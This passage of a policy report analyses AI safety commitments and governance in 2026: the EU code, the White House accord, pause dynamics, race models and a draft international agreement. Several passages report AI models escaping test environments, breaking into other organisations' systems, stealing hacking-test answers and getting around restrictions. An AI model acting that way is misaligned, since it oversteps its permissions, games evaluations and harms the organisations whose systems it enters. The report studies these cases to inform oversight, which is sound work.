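| Safety and security | A safety framework, risk assessments, security measures and incident reports | Only developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk |

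Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said that the copyright chapter went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

xAI is still legally required to document its models and have a copyright policy, and it must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets those duties. Meta must do the same for every duty that applies to its models. A company that leaves out a chapter keeps the same obligations, but it loses a convenient way of proving compliance and may receive more requests for information. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, include no other obligation that applies when a company ignores part of them.

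On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge whether it treats full signatories differently from xAI and Meta.

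The prospect of enforcement may have influenced companies earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta did so despite refusing to sign the code. But their models also became more capable during this period, which gave the companies another reason to revise their frameworks.

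Signing the code did not guarantee a good public record. Mistral signed all of it but came last in the institute's overall ranking. Stelling and colleagues note that the safety chapter requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. If the chapter applies to Mistral's models, the company may have given regulators a framework that the public has not seen.

### The White House accord of 2026

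On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
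- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the accord leaves any legislation for later, that Illinois has passed a law on safety audits, and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

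Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, the Singaporean news outlet CNA (2026) reports. (The White House statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.)

| Date | What is due | What an outsider could check, if the company disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team | Who is on the team and what authority it has |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor | Who the auditor is and what the contract covers |
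| 31 December 2026 | An announced process for introducing internal controls | What the company plans to do |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls | What the standards require |
| 31 January 2027 | A board committee meeting to review compliance, which the companies "will aim" to hold | Whether the committee met and what evidence it had |

The timetable puts auditors in place before the minimum standards they will check companies against. Auditors can then examine a company's existing controls and warn it about standards that would be impossible to test. This order also avoids the mistake in the North Korean agreement, which postponed full inspections until late in the exchange. But an auditor who helps to write the standards may later be reluctant to criticise them.

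The date for the board review is a bigger problem. The committee could meet on the day the minimum standards are due, before anyone could test the controls against them. No date has been announced for the auditor's first report. If the auditor tested the controls from February to April and reported in May, a board meeting in June could review evidence of how they worked. The January meeting could still approve the standards and the auditor's terms, as long as another meeting followed.

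The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI framework. The proposal reads as a list of obligations, but the institute describes it as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites." The accord now has dates, but it still has no rule requiring each check to be complete before the next begins.

### Whether companies do the cheap and visible elements first

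Critics of voluntary commitments suspect that companies begin with the cheap, visible elements. Some of the evidence fits this view. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments reported what their models could do, which also advertises their products, but only one showed it had a programme to detect insider threats. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments published frameworks but often left out measurable thresholds.

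However, the study of the White House commitments cannot properly test this claim. It gave points only for actions that companies had made public, so visible elements were bound to score higher. It also did not measure costs or record when each element was carried out, so it cannot show which elements companies carried out first.

Some of its results also count against the claim. Helping citizens understand AI is fairly cheap and good for publicity, but no company scored the point for doing so. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, although such schemes must be publicized to work. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not even published a framework by late 2025.

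Companies seem more willing to carry out commitments that serve their business or leave decisions to them. All 16 White House signatories joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government institute access to their models. In the study of the Seoul frameworks, the gap between typical and best practice was largest in risk governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and a company that combined its peers' best practices would have scored 75 per cent.

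Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. An audit team would cost most of these companies little compared with training a new model, and other industries have long experience with such teams. But auditors can delay a product launch or reveal that managers ignored a warning. The possibility that companies wanted to avoid this fits the results better than cost alone, though none of the studies examined why companies left elements out.

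### When a published policy misleads

A published policy misleads people who take it as evidence of what a company does. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. A company that ignores a detailed framework can therefore look safer than one that follows careful practices but describes them badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have this weakness.

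A misleading policy leaves the public worse off than no policy only if someone acts on the false impression. For example, a government might delay a law because it believes companies are already doing enough. Suppose a voluntary policy prevents harm worth 1 but reduces the chance of a law worth 10 from 50 to 30 per cent. Its net value is then −1. If the policy instead raises the chance to 60 per cent, because legislators can build on it, its net value is 2.

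There is some evidence that voluntary frameworks have helped legislators. The EU code and a California law, SB 53, both require safety frameworks like those companies first wrote voluntarily. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The evidence on the 2026 accord is less encouraging because Trump presents it as self-policing and opposes federal legislation. But he also opposed new AI rules before the accord, so the accord may not have changed the chance of a federal law.

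A policy is more useful as a first step if it is specific enough for outsiders to notice when the company breaks it. xAI had written that it would share evaluation results, so critics could point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Laws that punish companies for breaking their own policies may weaken this advantage by giving companies a reason to promise less. The EU avoids part of this problem by specifying what a policy must contain.

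Outside reviews can also make a published policy more reliable. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. Their value depends on whether the reviewers can see internal records and publish unfavourable findings. If a company chooses the reviewer, limits what the reviewer can examine and keeps the result private, outsiders still have to rely mostly on the company's word.

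### Compliance and safety

Full compliance would not prove that a company's models are safe. A company can set a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities and follow it exactly, but the threshold may be too high to stop a dangerous model. A company with a poor written policy may still have good safeguards. Studies of compliance therefore need to be kept separate from evidence about the models and how companies use them.

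METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides evidence about safety by describing a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. This kind of assessment can find either serious or low risk at a company, whether or not the company has kept all its promises.

Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also reported that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI had these serious failures of control even though they had the two highest scores in the studies of both the White House commitments and the Seoul frameworks.

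These incidents do not show that the commitments were useless. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models, and they may also test them more and disclose more of what goes wrong. A company that reports no incidents may have safer models or may not have looked for problems.

The AI Safety Index combines evidence about policies with evidence about harm, and its 37 indicators cover subjects as different as whistleblowing and the military use of AI. Its overall grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, therefore do not measure what share of its promises a company kept.

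To find out whether commitments improve safety, researchers need to know what companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report after signing, for instance six months later, explaining what they did to meet each commitment and whether the commitment changed their conduct. Researchers could then compare those changes with later test results and incidents, though they would still need outside access to check the companies' reports.

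## Holding back AI development while rivals continue

A company that keeps its Seoul promise to stop when risks exceed its own thresholds could make the world less safe if a rival that takes fewer precautions overtakes it and builds the most powerful systems first. This is a kind of leakage, because the lead in AI development moves to a less cautious company.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

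### A three-month pause and a nine-month pause

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, and both advance at the same speed. A will reach a dangerous level of capability in month 12 and B in month 18, and whichever system gets there first decides the outcome. If A does not pause, its system carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Three months of extra safety work would lower this to 8 per cent, and nine months would lower it to 5 per cent. B takes fewer precautions, so its system carries a 30 per cent risk.

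| What happens | A arrives | B arrives | Risk of catastrophe (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A does not pause | Month 12 | Month 18 | 10 |
| A pauses for three months | Month 15 | Month 18 | 8 |
| A pauses for nine months | Month 21 | Month 18 | 30 |
| Both pause for nine months | Month 21 | Month 27 | 5 |

The three-month pause uses up half of A's lead and lowers the risk. The nine-month pause lets B arrive first and triples the risk, although A's own system would have been safer than after the three-month pause.

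A also has to guess how long its lead is. If the lead is equally likely to be two months or ten, the average is still six months, but a three-month pause would have an even chance of letting B arrive first. The average risk rises to 19 per cent, so A would do better not to pause at all.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, propose a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that an American pause alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor did. These are rough estimates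 of the time needed to reach the current frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take. Scher and colleagues use the estimates to argue that a halt must cover every country.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case against pausing alone assumes that the lead is shorter than the pause. That may be wrong for a country. Anthropic itself describes the democracies' lead in computing power, the most important ingredient for frontier models, as substantial. But a single company may have a much shorter lead than its country, because another American company could overtake it long before a Chinese one did.

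A second assumption is that the rival continues at the same speed. A rival that learns from the leader's published methods and released models may slow down when the leader stops. If B advanced at only half speed during A's nine-month pause, it would arrive in the middle of month 22, after A, and the risk would be 5 per cent instead of 30. A rival that had begun to automate its own research might instead speed up.

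A pause increases the risk only if the rival is also more careless than the company that pauses. If B's system carried the same 10 per cent risk as A's, a nine-month pause would not change the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A careless programme matters here only if it could catch up. Companies at the frontier may differ less in how careful they are, and each has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its rivals.

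Finally, the argument depends on restraint not spreading, and Anthropic's chief executive believes it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and a practice that helps with recruitment is easier to copy than a pause that costs months of revenue.

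In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done before, and players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that a leader's restraint might encourage a rival to develop safely too, but that the leader might become less careful if it fell behind. AI executives may behave differently, since they have billions of dollars at stake and the players did not.

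The example also depends on the assumption that only the first dangerous system matters. That would be true if A could use its system to stop B's or defend against it. If A could not, both systems would pose a risk, whichever came first. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk would be 37 per cent without a pause and 33.5 per cent with A's nine-month pause, so pausing would reduce the risk slightly even if B never slowed down. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, but nobody has shown that a lead of a few months would be enough to prepare such a defence.

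### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models how competition affects precautions. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

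A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added to the risk of disaster without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each team sets *s* at 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

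The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster, in per cent. Each row after the first changes one feature of the race.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Less enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Five teams | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| Skill matters more (*µ* = 2) | 0 | 33 | 42 |

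Enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous, and extra competitors usually do too. But extra competitors can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. If every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only the precautions its lead allows, so a team that is careful when far ahead becomes reckless as a rival catches up.

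Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when one team holds back alone, but it can be calculated from the rules of their model. In the first race in the table, where the teams have no knowledge of capabilities, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team commits itself to complete safety and the other keeps its precautions at 0.5, the other team wins seven times in eight, but the risk falls to 44 per cent. If the other team adjusts to the commitment, it raises its precautions to 0.82, because a team that expects to win easily has less reason to cut corners, and the risk falls to 12 per cent.

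The result changes if the other team sets its precautions at 0.2 whatever the careful team does. The risk is then 73 per cent when the careful team chooses 0.5 and 78 per cent when it chooses complete safety. In this model, one-sided restraint raises the risk when a reckless rival does not respond to it, but lowers it when the rival is an ordinary competitor.

Better safety knowledge can also backfire if developers use it to go faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies when this happens. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), their model combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races.

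A hypothetical example shows how the problem can arise. A developer faces a 20 per cent risk of disaster at full speed and 5 per cent at half speed. It will not accept more than 10 per cent, so it goes at half speed. New safety methods then halve the risk at each speed, which brings full speed within the developer's limit. If it speeds up, its risk is 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent before the new methods. A developer already going at full speed would see its risk fall from 20 to 10 per cent. The new methods do harm only where fear of a disaster had been holding a developer back.

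Both models are theoretical. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or how much time they save by cutting corners, so the percentages illustrate incentives rather than estimate the danger from real systems.

### Clauses about rivals in company policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes in the current policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

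An appendix to the policy makes some commitments depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
| --- | --- |
| It has a significant lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at the frontier can make such an argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
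| A careless competitor is level or ahead | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The first two commitments apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that had helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promise to delay when ahead holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Similarly, the leading team's precautions in the race model depend on how far ahead it is of the next team. The policy restricts Anthropic least in a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the race model.

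The second commitment works somewhat like a minimum participation clause, since it binds Anthropic only when its competitors have good safeguards. But a treaty's threshold depends on a public count of ratifications, whereas Anthropic has to judge those safeguards itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. One secretive competitor could keep the commitment from taking effect.

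GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A looser promise may therefore lead to more honest risk reports.

An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A LessWrong commenter on the post objected that the old policy had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter is right about what outsiders could rely on, since a promise that the company could rewrite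 if rivals did not match it was already weaker than its wording suggested.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

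When several companies have clauses like these, one careless release could lead a second company to relax its safeguards, which would give a third a reason to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than the rival would slow this process but not stop it.

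### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a hacking test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered only some of its work. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks for models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

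OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, after more of its agents had got around their restrictions. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

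Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect model weights. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

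Anthropic did not immediately copy OpenAI's September pause and kept releasing new models during the autumn. It slowed down about two months after the pause, which could mean that restraint spread. But both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both companies faced public pressure, so Anthropic might have slowed down without OpenAI's example.

It is equally hard to tell whether rivals gained. OpenAI itself described a "real competitive cost", and Amodei also called Anthropic's delays costly, but neither company has published a figure that outsiders could check. Anthropic's market value fell from $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, to about $1.3 trillion, but AI shares were falling generally.

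These pauses lasted weeks or, at most, a few months. A six-week delay would use up a quarter of a six-month lead, so it is like the three-month pause in the example, which lowered the risk. No leading company has yet tried a pause like the nine-month one, and the evidence from 2026 is little help in predicting what would happen if one did.

The American government also held companies back that summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Like a voluntary pause, a restriction on one company's models can shift the lead to its rivals, unless the government applies the same rule to all companies.

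### Pausing together

If A and B both pause for nine months, A stays ahead and the risk falls to 5 per cent. Each would need to know that the other had stopped. Coordinated pausing is meant to provide that assurance by having developers stop under the same conditions and an outside body check that they have.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. Experts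 told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted a neutral way to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone.

Amodei turned this concern into a three-step plan in a September essay and restated the plan in a November essay. One company can begin the first step, but the other two steps require governments.

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 |
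| --- | --- |
| Companies admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees | Anthropic and OpenAI have made the commitment, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators |
| Democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI | Anthropic and OpenAI have made competing proposals, but no joint system is in place |
| The United States coordinates with China on safety and keeps its export controls | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

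The first step is further along than the others, and the White House accord encouraged similar measures across the industry. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators need that access to be useful in a coordinated pause, because they cannot assure rivals that a company has stopped its training runs unless they can see those runs.

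On the second step, the two companies disagree about who should decide. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes shared standards that would limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say who would verify the limits or what would happen if someone broke them. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could test models and block their training or release.

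He also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

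OpenAI would set its limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own results. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the results because OpenAI calculates them with its internal code.

Publishing capabilities could also raise or lower the risk from the race. In the race model, when each team already knows its own capability, revealing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent if enmity is moderate, but raises it from 33 to 42 per cent if enmity is high and skill matters more. A coordinated pause requires different information, namely whether each company has stopped and what safeguards it uses.

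### Objections to slowing down at all

Some opponents reject even a coordinated slowdown on national security grounds. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out their reasoning in order to dispute it. These opponents hold that the strongest state deters attack, so a country that stops for safety checks makes itself vulnerable. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued decades earlier that a clear imbalance of power prevents war, because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. This reasoning assumes that the leading state controls what it builds. A state would gain little security from being first to build a system that attacks targets nobody chose, as OpenAI's models did in July.

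Amodei supports slowing down but opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room to pause. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident about safety or how he would notice if he were wrong.

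Delay also has drawbacks that coordination cannot remove. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They still prefer it because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably reject a long halt even if every country joined.

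Thezvi asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his disagreement with the MIRI researchers is mainly about whether such a pause is possible. If not, better verification and a deal with China would not change his mind, because he would object to giving up the benefits of AI that he thinks companies can build safely.

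## Proposals to bring in an international AI agreement by stages

A halt that included every relevant country would need agreed limits, a way to check compliance and a way to begin. The 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains a full draft agreement and a six-stage plan for building up to it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and their governments would be the first members of its Executive Council.

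### How the parts of the MIRI draft fit together

The draft limits how much computation developers can use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chip, one chip would need 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 chips would need less than three hours.

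Developers could not do training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. These limits are low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could still use models that already exist.

| Part | What it does | What goes wrong if only this part is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
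| Training limits | Ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones | Developers can make models more capable by using more chips |
| Chip tracking | Finds AI chips, moves groups larger than 16 H100s (or their equivalent) into monitored facilities and checks their use | No government can tell whether the others obey the training limits |
| Research restrictions | Forbid work on more capable general AI and work that would undermine verification | Developers reach the same capability with less computation |
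| Export controls | Keep chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement | Outsiders can build what members have given up |
| Enforcement | Begins with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | A state can break the rules openly without a penalty |

The training limits would weaken over time without the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²², and its developer would no longer need approval. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, could train such a model in two years today, or in nine days after four years of progress.

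An agreement without research restrictions would still delay dangerous systems. Suppose such a system would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the agreement would prevent it for a little over six years. That would probably be better than no agreement, provided governments used the time well. A sudden discovery could shorten this period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

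Enforcement is more likely to do harm if it is adopted without the other parts of the agreement. The draft lets a state act against a suspected project before the Executive Council has reviewed the case. Without agreed limits and inspectors, a state could use the same right to attack a rival on suspicion alone. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with inspectors.

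### The six stages

Scher and colleagues present their stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. They list the steps, and the last two columns of the table contain assessments of the costs and of what the parties could undo.

| Stage | Main steps | Who bears the cost | What is hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. First promises | The American and Chinese leaders renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. States start to track chips and study verification | Governments, mainly in money and staff | Very little |
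| 2. Communication | The two governments open secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and give notice of large training runs | Governments and developers that reveal their plans | Information already shared |
| 3. Negotiation and tests | They negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used | Data-centre owners that admit inspectors | What inspectors have learned |
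| 4. Full agreement | The limits, chip tracking and research restrictions take effect | AI companies, their investors and researchers, and the United States, which gives up its lead | A lost lead and any destroyed chips |
| 5. Preparation | Researchers and governments work on making superintelligence safe | Everyone who would have benefited from better AI sooner | The benefits lost during the delay |
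| 6. Superintelligence | The world builds it with the safeguards it has developed | Everyone, if the safeguards fail | Possibly everything |

If the parties stopped after stage one, nobody could check whether they kept their promises, but they would know more about where the chips are. If they stopped after stage two, each government would know more about the other's AI. This could prevent a false alarm, but each side would also know where to find the other's data centres in a conflict.

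Stopping after stage three would leave working inspections but no limits for inspectors to enforce. The textile importers left about half of their promised liberalisation until the last day, and this plan leaves the entire training ban until stage four. Negotiators could instead agree during stage three on a ceiling for the size of training runs, set above any run then planned, and lower it as inspections improved. That would have little effect on developers at first and test whether inspectors could enforce a real rule.

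Whether stopping after stage four would be a failure depends on how dangerous superintelligence is likely to be. Stage five could stall because researchers would have to solve safety problems without building the more capable models they are worried about, and a failure in stage six might be permanent.

The order within stage four is better designed. Owners would have to register groups of at least 10,000 H100s on the first day, groups of 1,000 by day 10, groups of 100 by day 100 and groups of 16 within two years. A group of 1,000 would take 12 days to complete a banned run and a group of 100 would take 117, so each deadline falls shortly before a group of that size could finish. But a group of 100,000 could complete a banned run on the first morning, so inspectors would need to be at the largest sites before the ban began. This makes the tests in stage three essential.

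### Incomplete membership and incomplete content

In a post about states that stay outside the agreement, MIRI claims that if only some states join, the most cautious slow down while the reckless race ahead, which raises the odds of AI takeover, extinction or war. This seems to conflict with its claim in the same post that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" for a coalition that controls chipmaking equipment, monitors large groups of chips and checks their use.

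Both claims can be true, because the result depends on which states stay out. The claim about reckless outsiders applies to states with enough chips and skill to catch up, as in the estimate that an American pause alone might gain six months. The claim about coalitions is based on the narrow supply chain for AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced ones.

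A coalition without China would have trouble relying on these controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. With 100,000 of them, a developer could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

If China joined, chip controls would work much better against the remaining states. An outsider with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years of algorithmic progress at the recent worldwide rate, it could get the same result in a little over four months. An isolated country would probably progress more slowly than the whole world does now, but it could recruit researchers from member states. The draft therefore bars members' citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere.

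MIRI points out that every country outside the agreement also adds to the cost of monitoring. This cost is highest at the beginning, when there are few members to share it, so small countries have reason to wait. The United States and China could make it cheaper for small countries to join by joining first and paying for most of the early monitoring.

Neither claim addresses agreements with incomplete content. If every state joined but the research restrictions were dropped to win support, there would be no outsiders to overtake the members, but the training limits would gradually stop working for everyone as better algorithms made them obsolete. Adding members can reduce the danger from outsiders, but it does not solve this problem.

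### A treaty that pauses only when necessary

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting development continue under supervision. Developers using more than a certain amount of training computation would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

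This conditional treaty requires less of states at the start than the MIRI draft does. States could join without agreeing that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and the audits would be the only burden on developers at first. But the pause depends on tests that cannot yet show whether a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the British government's AI Security Institute, which warns against treating its tests as a safety certificate.

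When tests are unreliable, the result depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's proposal for tests that would clearly show policymakers a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence of safety. Most projects would probably continue if inspectors had to prove danger, but most might stop if developers had to prove safety, and the conditional treaty would then come close to the halt that MIRI wants.

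The level at which oversight begins is just as contested. In the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review, starting thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference.

Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a test to reveal danger because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. If a developer has already trained a model with that capability, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would also have to control how people use the model.

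### Building verification first

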